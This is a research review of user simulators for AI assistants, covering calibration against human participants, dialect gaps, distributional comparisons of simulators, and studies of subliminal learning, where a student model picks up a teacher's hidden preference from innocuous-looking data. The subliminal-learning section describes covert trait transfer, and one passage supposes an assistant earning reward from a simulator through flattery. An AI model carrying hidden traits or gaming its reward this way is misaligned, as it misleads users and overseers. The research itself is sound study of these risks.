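Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the assistant on all the retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gap of nearly 9 points would look like real progress if it were between two versions of an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark during training, which could explain part of the gap.

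A comparison can give the same result when a different model simulates the human, even if the scores change. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested whether help from a simulated human improves an AI agent's work. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the help improved the work with each of the four models that played the human.

For their human study, Seshadri and colleagues sorted retail tasks by difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, which gives six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, and picked three tasks at each level. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each tried four of the 18 tasks. If $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at level $i$, and $s_i$ is the success rate there, the calibration error is

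$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|.$$

The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% with the simulated customer. The calibration error was 15.1 points, much larger than the gap between these averages, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that the simulated customer never completed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it completed 60% of the time. The reported averages imply that the simulation was also too optimistic, by roughly 10 points, across the other four levels of simulated success.

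The simulation's pessimism about the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers sorted them. Nobody can do worse than 0%, so any error at that level makes the simulation look pessimistic. With only five runs, a task that the simulated customer would complete 30% of the time still has a $0.7^5$, or about 17%, chance of failing every time, so the simulated customer could probably have completed some of these tasks. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level.

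Chance in how the tasks were sorted can't so easily explain the gap on the moderate tasks. Simulated customers complete about 68% of all retail tasks, so running the tasks at the 60% level more times should, if anything, raise their score and widen the gap.

People's behavior in the failed conversations is a better explanation. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the assistant was at fault in 48.9% and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the assistant was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%, through misunderstandings, ambiguity or doing only part of what the instruction required. Moderate tasks plausibly leave the most room for customer error, since the assistant can do them if the customer explains the goal clearly. An assistant that practiced only with simulated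 customers would have less reason to check whether the customer had left something out.

Some of the 15.1 points would appear even in a comparison between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.081, or 8.1 points, between their groups of participants, though they used more tasks and sorted them by average success across all the simulators. Seshadri and colleagues don't report such a figure.

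Stand-ins sometimes look much better when their agreement with people is compared with people's agreement with one another. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), an assistant works with a person who carries out tasks in a simulated world. On 36 tasks, the outcomes of a Gemini 3.1 stand-in matched those of each of three human participants 84% of the time on average, and the participants' outcomes matched one another's 85% of the time. Carrying out instructions probably leaves less room for individual habits than explaining what one wants.

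### Whose customers the simulator resembles

The success rate with US participants was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They had recruited white participants for the first group and Black participants for the second, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups.

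The simulated customer's 50.0% success rate was almost the same as the first group's but nearly 11 points higher than the second's. The calibration errors were 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who relied on the simulation would not see that the assistant served the second group worse.

| US participants | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
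|---|---|---|
| Success, ages 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| Success, ages 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| Success, ages 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| Right action with wrong details, all ages | 25.2% | 39.0% |

The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figure is the least certain. The last row suggests that the assistant often worked out what kind of change the customer wanted but got the particulars wrong, such as the item or option. An assistant that learned how wording relates to goals from a simulator that writes mostly like one group would probably make more of these mistakes with everyone else. This is also an inference, since the assistant tested here hadn't trained on the simulator.

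Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Adjusting the simulator made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai brought it 7.9 points closer to Indian participants, but a typical Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi moved it 8.6 points further from Kenyan participants.

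### Participants with assigned goals

The participants in both studies were also standing in for real customers. Researchers paid them to pursue assigned goals, and none of them would actually receive the keyboard. Seshadri and colleagues told participants to complete every request in the instruction. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which the participant hadn't played the role well enough, so the human data depended partly on a model's judgments. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

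Assigned goals also affect what counts as a mistake. When a participant forgot to mention the backlight, the researchers could blame the participant for the failure. A real customer who doesn't mention a backlight may not care about having one.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, by Liang Chen, draws on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who had their own reasons for using a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point, had it write the parent's next message, and used another model to classify both that message and the real one. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?" The simulator matched parents who did pay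 much more closely.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. On average, it now showed about as much interest as the real parents. But it still showed too much interest when simulating parents who never paid, and now showed too little when simulating those who did. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested, but not to predict which parents would be.

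Even a perfect simulator would show this pattern, so that conclusion goes too far. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One now writes "busy" and never pays, while the other asks the price and pays. A perfect simulator would write each message half the time, so it would seem too interested compared with the first parent and too reluctant compared with the second. The uninstructed simulator expressed more interest than real parents did on average, across both kinds of parent, and that evidence holds up.

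That excess was largest after a sales pitch. Simulated parents responded by weighing the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real parents. An assistant trained with these simulated parents would probably learn to assume that people who have just heard a pitch are considering the offer, when many of them are trying to end the conversation.

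## Twenty-four simulators compared with real coding and writing chats

Customers on τ-bench, whether people or simulators, follow a script, but most people who open a chat assistant have their own goal and no instructions for pursuing it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people in this looser setting. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave 24 simulators the same goals, as summarized by GPT-4o. Twenty-two of the simulators were chat models told to act like a user, and two were fine-tuned to do so. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, played the assistant for all of them.

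### From a conversation to a cluster

A language model first reads each conversation and describes the user's behavior along six facets:

- what the user requests, and how fully they specify it
- how they respond to the assistant's answers
- what background they give, and when
- their tone, politeness and length of message
- what each message does in the dialogue, in a short description
- what each message does, in labels from a fixed list of twelve, such as "inform", "negate" and "thank"

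The instructions forbid words that reveal the topic, so a request for a Python script becomes a request for "the target artifact". Comparing the raw conversations instead made simulators look much more like people, because both were discussing the same subjects.

An embedding model then turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. A clustering program sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters, grouping conversations in which users behaved alike. $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$, and $Q(c)$ is the share of simulated ones. The rest of the method compares these two sets of shares.

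The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

It is large when the simulator seldom does something that many people do, which means low recall. The backward version, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, is large when the simulator often does something that few people do, which means low precision. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both by comparing each list with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

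$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

It runs from 0 for identical lists to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for lists with no cluster in common. Here is an invented example with three clusters:

| | Terse commands | Detailed requests | Effusive thanks | Forward KL | Backward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – | – |
| Simulator A | 2% | 96% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
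| Simulator B | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.18 |

Simulator A almost never writes terse commands. The terse-command cluster adds $0.49\ln(0.49/0.02)\approx 1.57$ to its forward KL, and the second cluster, which A overproduces, subtracts 0.33. Simulator B's main fault is that it thanks the assistant too often, so its backward KL is larger than its forward KL. The two simulators have nearly equal JS values.

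A single empty cluster can make KL infinite, so Mehri and colleagues smoothed the shares before calculating it. The smoothing seems to have been heavy, because without it JS cannot exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL values, yet in the published results all three are usually about the same size. The JS values are therefore a better guide to the size of a gap.

To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 volunteers sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The volunteers picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The ranking of simulators changed little when the researchers used other embedding models or between 50 and 2,000 clusters.

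### How far simulators are from people

For a baseline, the researchers matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. These two samples of real users differed by a JS of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the closest simulator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, GPT-5.4 by 0.248, and the worst simulator, a small Qwen model, by 0.608. Every simulator did worse on writing, where the smallest difference was 0.411.

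The comparison with real users is somewhat unfair to the simulators. Both samples of real users had talked to versions of ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a better assistant that gives its users less to correct. Some of the gap between real and simulated users therefore comes from the change of assistant, but the differences among simulators don't, because they all talked to the same assistant.

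Much of the gap on coding is in communication style, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's JS was 0.550, compared with 0.126 for requests and 0.202 for background information. An assistant learns more about the user's goal from requests and background information than from style, so training on this simulator may distort intent modeling less than the overall figure suggests. The writing results are less reassuring, because the JS for requests alone was 0.354.

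The clusters also show which simulated behaviors are unrealistic. In coding chats, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as likely as people to ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out an error. It seldom wrote the terse, commanding messages of people who treat the assistant as a tool. It also added unrealistic enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells, much as the far older GPT-4o did when it played customers on τ-bench.

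Larger models did not reliably match human behavior more closely. The gap shrank steadily with size in only two families, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The 8-billion-parameter Llama came closer than the 70-billion one on both tasks. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the largest did best on coding, but the 9-billion version beat the 35-billion one.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may worsen its simulation of users more than a larger model size improves it. On writing, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's JS worsened from 0.557 to 0.609 after this post-training. Mehri and colleagues tested only this pair of models on one task, so they treat the result as preliminary.

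Mixing simulators narrowed the gap a little. Randomly choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 to play each user lowered the JS on coding to 0.226. In the invented example, an equal mix of A and B gives 0.12 because each simulator dilutes the other's excess. Mixing doesn't help when both simulators have the same faults. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to the largest Gemma model raised the gap on coding from 0.297 to 0.346.

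Many simulators share the same faults. For 30% of simulator pairs, the JS was below 0.10, far less than the distance from either simulator to people. A developer who trains an assistant with several chat models as users may therefore get much less variety than they would expect from the number of models. UserLM-8B, one of the two fine-tuned simulators, was the least like the others.

### Training a model to write the user's side

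UserLM-8B comes from *Flipping the Dialogue*, which trained a model to imitate the user's side of a conversation. Suh and colleagues used the same method for their fine-tuned simulator. A conversation with three user messages becomes four training examples, one for each message and one for a marker that ends the chat. *Flipping the Dialogue* made about a million examples from 343,951 WildChat conversations.

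Each example also includes a summary of the user's goal, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. The summary lets people direct the simulator toward a task, but it is deliberately vague because the simulator would copy the details of a complete description into its messages. The researchers started from a base model because simulators that started from an assistant model were worse at predicting what people wrote.

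They blame assistant training for chat models' failings as simulated users, because assistants are meant to be thorough, clear and willing to change course. Two of their tests show this. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its role only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8B, and otherwise tried to answer its own question. In the other test, the assistant can't answer and proposes a different topic. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8B.

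The second failing matters most for learning about intent because it hides the assistant's misunderstandings, as when an airline customer simulated by GPT-4o asked for bags on the wrong booking. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real user had, so an assistant would rarely encounter a user who gives up.

The researchers then tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 math and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so the score with real users could be even lower or much higher.

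UserLM-8B made the tasks harder partly in ways that people would, by paraphrasing, repeating itself and varying how much it revealed at a time. But it also conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands. Unlike a real user's added demands, which are part of what the user wants, these have nothing to do with the goal the test is scoring, and the assistant may fail for trying to satisfy them.

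### Two rankings in nearly opposite order

The other fine-tuned simulator in Mehri and colleagues' comparison was HumanLM-opinion, which its developers trained to match both the wording of a person's reply and the state of mind behind it. It came second of 24 on coding and fifth on writing. UserLM-8B came seventh on coding and first on writing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* ranked UserLM-8B in the bottom third of 31 simulators and HumanLM-opinion last.

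The disagreement goes beyond these two. Seven simulators appear in both studies. In the table, a lower JS and a higher User-Sim Index are better.

| Simulator | JS, coding | JS, writing | User-Sim Index on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.533 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 0.537 | 67.8 |
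| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 | 64.6 |

The rank correlation between the studies' rankings is −0.68 for coding and −0.75 for writing, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Seven simulators are too few to establish that the rankings run in opposite directions, but there is no sign of agreement.

Overlap with the training data can explain only a little of this. UserLM-8B was trained on WildChat, which also supplied the conversations for the comparison, so Mehri and colleagues advise caution about its results. But without the two fine-tuned simulators, the correlation for the other five is still −0.7 on both tasks. UserLM-8B also predicts people's messages well in PRISM, a separate collection of chats, where its perplexity was 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the better of two Llama chat models.

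The difference between open chat and assigned tasks explains more, at least for the fine-tuned simulators. UserLM-8B was trained on vague one-line goals, but on τ-bench it had to act out detailed instructions with names, order numbers and fallback requests. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

Results from later simulators support this explanation. *OdysSim* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a much wider mix of human behavior, including role-play with written scenarios. The model wasn't trained on customer-service dialogues like τ-bench's, but its User-Sim Index was close to that of DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored highest of the original 31. Removing the scenarios from the training of a small version raised its perplexity on role-play by 25%. *MIMESIS*, whose training included customer-support scenarios, scored higher on the index than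 the frontier chat models it was compared with. So a small model fine-tuned on human behavior can still simulate customers well if it also learns to follow a script.

This can't be why Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly, because it follows complicated instructions well. The way the index counts words probably matters more. The index scores each behavior by the ratio of two rates, so rare phrases can have a large effect. On 50 of the τ-bench tasks, people asked what the assistant meant in 0.8% of their messages, and GPT-5-mini never did. GPT-5-mini scored zero out of 100 for this difference of less than one message in a hundred. Such a difference would barely affect Mehri and colleagues' clusters. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on the index's style, clarification and error-reaction scores, which all rely on these kinds of counts.

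Direct evidence also shows that the word counts miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users who were building apps, games and other things with an assistant. The faults included approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal and revealing all the requirements at the start. None of the ten faults reliably lowered the behavioral part of the User-Sim Index. Three other sets of measures each caught five or six. The researchers' own set caught all ten, but they designed it to fill the gaps they had found in the others.

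These sessions were very different from customer service, where the index might do better. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also did not test the clustering method. Because that method compares overall frequencies, it would miss a simulator that links common behaviors to the wrong goals, as in the broken function example.

The two studies therefore seem to disagree about the fine-tuned simulators mostly because they used different tasks, and about the general chat models mostly because they used different measures. Researchers could test this by applying each measure to the other study's conversations. If the clusters also put UserLM-8B near the bottom on τ-bench, the task would explain the disagreement about that model, but if they put it near the top, the word counts would explain it.

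For now, developers should rely on the ranking from the setting most like the one their assistant will work in. Training results fit this advice. UserLM-8B beats every chat model on writing but not on coding, and in Suh and colleagues' study, a simulator trained the same way produced a better assistant for writing but not for coding. Even within one setting, there may be no single best simulator. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, one ranked assistants most accurately and another behaved most like the users.

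### Real profiles and an unhelpful shopping assistant

Developers often try to make a role-playing simulator more realistic by writing traits into its instructions. *RealUserSim*, by Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), describes a problem with this called directive amplification. According to the summary in *MIMESIS*, hand-written instructions lead to exaggerated behavior, and how exaggerated it is depends on the model. The customers GPT-5-mini played on τ-bench are a likely example. After the researchers told them to express some doubt, they did so about twice as often as real people.

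*RealUserSim* takes its behavioral profiles from real interactions instead. This should keep the traits realistic, though a model still has to act them out. On its benchmark, the nine-billion-parameter *MIMESIS* simulator scored 13.4 points higher than Claude Opus 5, the best of the general chat models tested. Assistants trained with *MIMESIS* also did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine simulated users that neither had practiced with, but that test included no people.

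None of these comparisons show how a simulator reacts to an assistant unlike those in its training data, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such assistants. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test for this from Google Research. Paid participants shopped for clothes with a chat assistant, as if they meant to buy something. Without knowing it, some got a helpful assistant and others got one that misread their keywords, went off topic and searched badly. The dataset contains more than 4,000 conversations, with participants' reports of their satisfaction and frustration at every turn.

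The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One had only instructions, one also saw similar human conversations at each turn, and one was fine-tuned on the transcripts. In a test the researchers call counterfactual validation, the two simulators that used human data saw only conversations with the helpful assistant, and then all three talked to the unhelpful one.

The simulator with only instructions kept writing polite, patient messages. The other two simulators' messages became more frustrated and rejected more of the suggestions, as people's had, even though their examples included no conversations with this assistant. They presumably combined patterns from the shopper examples with patterns of annoyance already in the underlying model. Human examples therefore seem to help beyond the situations they record, which is encouraging for training. But a separate classifier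 still recognized nearly all the simulated conversations, including those from the fine-tuned model, because their grammar was flawless and their turn-taking too regular.

Training is also supposed to make an assistant better, which is a different direction of change from the one tested here. The assistant may find unfamiliar ways to get favorable responses from the simulator, such as flattery or long, confident answers. People's reactions to a new kind of persuasive answer are harder to predict than their annoyance at a bad search, and a simulator that predicts them wrongly will reward the assistant for such answers. Meshi and Goldman leave for future work the training of assistants with these simulators and the testing of those assistants on real shoppers.

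## Student models that take on a teacher model's habits

A model that stands in for people has habits of its own, and an assistant that trains on its text may acquire them. Researchers have mostly studied this with a teacher model that writes text and a student model that trains on it. In the main experiments, the teacher writes answers, as an assistant would, or produces data such as lists of numbers. It doesn't play a user, so the results apply only indirectly to simulated users.

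### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, many developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning smaller open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability student models gained this way. Their students had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The training data, up to 150 million tokens, came from about 50,000 conversations shared online, 27,000 answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

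About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, which surprised the researchers. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Tests with known answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations didn't improve scores on this test or on tests of coding and general knowledge, but starting from a larger model did.

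The students had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. The last column below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| | Before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

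In one example, a student model's explanation of the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms had an overview, a list and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but nearly all of it was wrong. A crowdworker who doesn't know the subject can easily miss the errors. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that training on a stronger model's answers may even teach a student model to guess, because it is trained to state facts it hasn't learned.

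Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training the larger student on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised its score from 20 to 27. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out passing ability from one model to another, but it does show that a modest amount of general conversation passes on style much more readily than knowledge.

Later distillation methods (ways of training a student on a teacher's outputs) give the student more to learn from. Gudibande and colleagues had only ChatGPT's text, but a developer who runs the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token, so it learns from situations its own mistakes have led to, as in DAgger. Tang, Anand and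 Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this method is increasingly common in the later stages of training. It can pass on more of the teacher's knowledge and more of its unintended traits.

### Recognizing which model wrote a text

Models' habits are distinctive enough to identify them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model to identify which model wrote an answer. On new answers it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for four sizes of Qwen2.5, at 59.8% compared with 25% for guessing.

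To find out which features of the answers identify the model that wrote them, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used another language model to paraphrase, translate and summarize the answers.

| What the classifier could see | Correct, five models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
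| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote a text, but the results for paraphrases and translations show that the models also differ in content. ChatGPT tends to give background and detail, while Claude keeps to the main points. Having a second model reword a stand-in's messages would therefore remove some of the phrases the stand-in uses most, but it wouldn't hide which model the messages came from.

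A classifier needs only a small, consistent difference to tell models apart, so this result can hold even if many chat models behave alike when they play users, as Mehri and colleagues found. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model about half the time, and an opening word reveals little about what a user wants. The 97.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how differently an assistant would understand users if a developer switched to another stand-in.

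Sun and colleagues also tested whether students inherit these habits. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time. They then trained Llama and Gemma on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy at telling their answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. After fine-tuning, a model's style depends more on who wrote its training text than on which model it was before.

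### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student inherits a trait that, unlike a style, a reader of the training data would miss. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher and never saw the instructions, but it began to name the owl as its favorite animal.

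Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and a love of cats. They trained each student on 25,800 number sequences. A student trained with LoRA named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, while one whose weights could all change during training did so only 3% of the time. LoRA is a common method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them, which the researchers made as small as possible.

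The more restricted student acquired more of the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, a student with many free weights can memorize the sequences, while a restricted one has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, and becoming more like a model that loves cats is such a change. With 500,000 sequences, memorizing became harder and the unrestricted student acquired the preference too. This corrects an earlier conclusion in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used one learning rate for additions of every size.

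Nief and colleagues also trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. With the same system prompt, the student named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in about 13%, compared with 8.9% before training. A developer who tests for inherited traits under a different prompt from the one users will get could therefore miss most of the effect.

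### Why the same starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Call these weights $\theta_0$, and suppose a little training on some trait has moved the teacher to $\theta_0+\Delta_T$. The student now trains to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, so one step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, moves the student by

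$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T.$$

Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher's change whenever that change affects the outputs, and never moves away from it. If the teacher's change came from one step of gradient descent on the trait, the student's step also improves its performance on the trait or leaves it unchanged. The inputs can be unrelated to the trait. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* for a network in which the trait and the unrelated outputs share all but the last layer.

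An invented model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Weight $a$ sets the strength of the model's preference for cats, and the model's number output is $2a+b$. Both weights start at zero, and the teacher's training raises $a$ by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.2. A student with the same wiring takes one training step with learning rate $\eta=0.2$, which raises $a$ by 0.08 and $b$ by 0.04. The student now matches the teacher's output exactly and has most of the teacher's preference for cats. A student whose number output is $-2a+b$ can match the same output by raising $b$ by 0.04 and lowering $a$ by 0.08, which reduces its preference for cats.

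The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the proof as a local result that offers no guarantee once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests a full training run. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, but it then recognized 55.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

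The student's steps pointed slightly toward better digit recognition about 78% of the time. Their average cosine with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When the researchers removed this small component from each step, digit recognition fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, the mechanism in the theorem seems to account for nearly all of the effect.

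Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The student also did not acquire a preference for animals whose direction had no effect when added to the original model.

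### When teacher and student are different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This control suggests that the numbers contain no general code for "owl" that any model could read. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of the model used as both teacher and student made the transfer stronger. This supports the same view, because we would expect that result if accidental connections in the weights carry the trait.

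The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer to begin, but not whether it is necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with small language models that differed in known ways. They counted the students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and measured how far those students had moved from their own controls.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
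|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The preference passed from teacher to student in every condition, so the two don't have to share a model, but the effect was usually small when they didn't. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the largest transfers between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

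The gap between related and unrelated models may shrink with on-policy distillation. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, students from the teacher's own base model did not consistently take on its habits more than other students did. The text contained no animal names, but the probabilities still showed how likely the teacher was to use one. Leaving those names out of the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

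Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to hint at it. Student models from other families still acquired the preference. People and models later read the remaining answers and found faint traces of it in many of them. For simulated users, transfer through prose matters more than transfer through numbers, because users write prose and because transfer through prose doesn't depend on a shared base model.

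In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a student model picked up a skill, rather than a simple trait like a preference, from unrelated text. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, leaving out any that touched on counting or spelling. They then trained a student with the same base model on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained only one type of layer in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

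The student learned a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, only when it saw the teacher's probabilities. Its predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's text alone explained none. Access to the teacher's probabilities and a shared base model both helped here. Gudibande and colleagues had neither, since they used only ChatGPT's text and students with a different base.

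### Three ways a stand-in's habits could reach an assistant

An assistant might write like its stand-in, exploit the stand-in's quirks for reward, or respond to users as if they behaved like the stand-in. Different kinds of studies provide the evidence for these effects.

There is direct evidence that a model trained to reproduce another model's text will write like it. This evidence applies to the coding assistant that learned from Gemma-written programs, but much less to a chat assistant that practices with a simulated user. Training reinforces the chat assistant's own replies and uses the simulator's messages only as input, so the assistant is unlikely to adopt their style.

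Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain much in either case, because the teacher and student didn't start from the same weights. Llama and Qwen models were trained on Gemma's programs. Suh and colleagues' assistant and simulators were all Qwen2.5 models, but they differed in size (3 and 14 billion parameters), so they can't have shared starting weights. The risk would be greater if a developer used one model to write the user's actions and then trained a copy of it to continue them.

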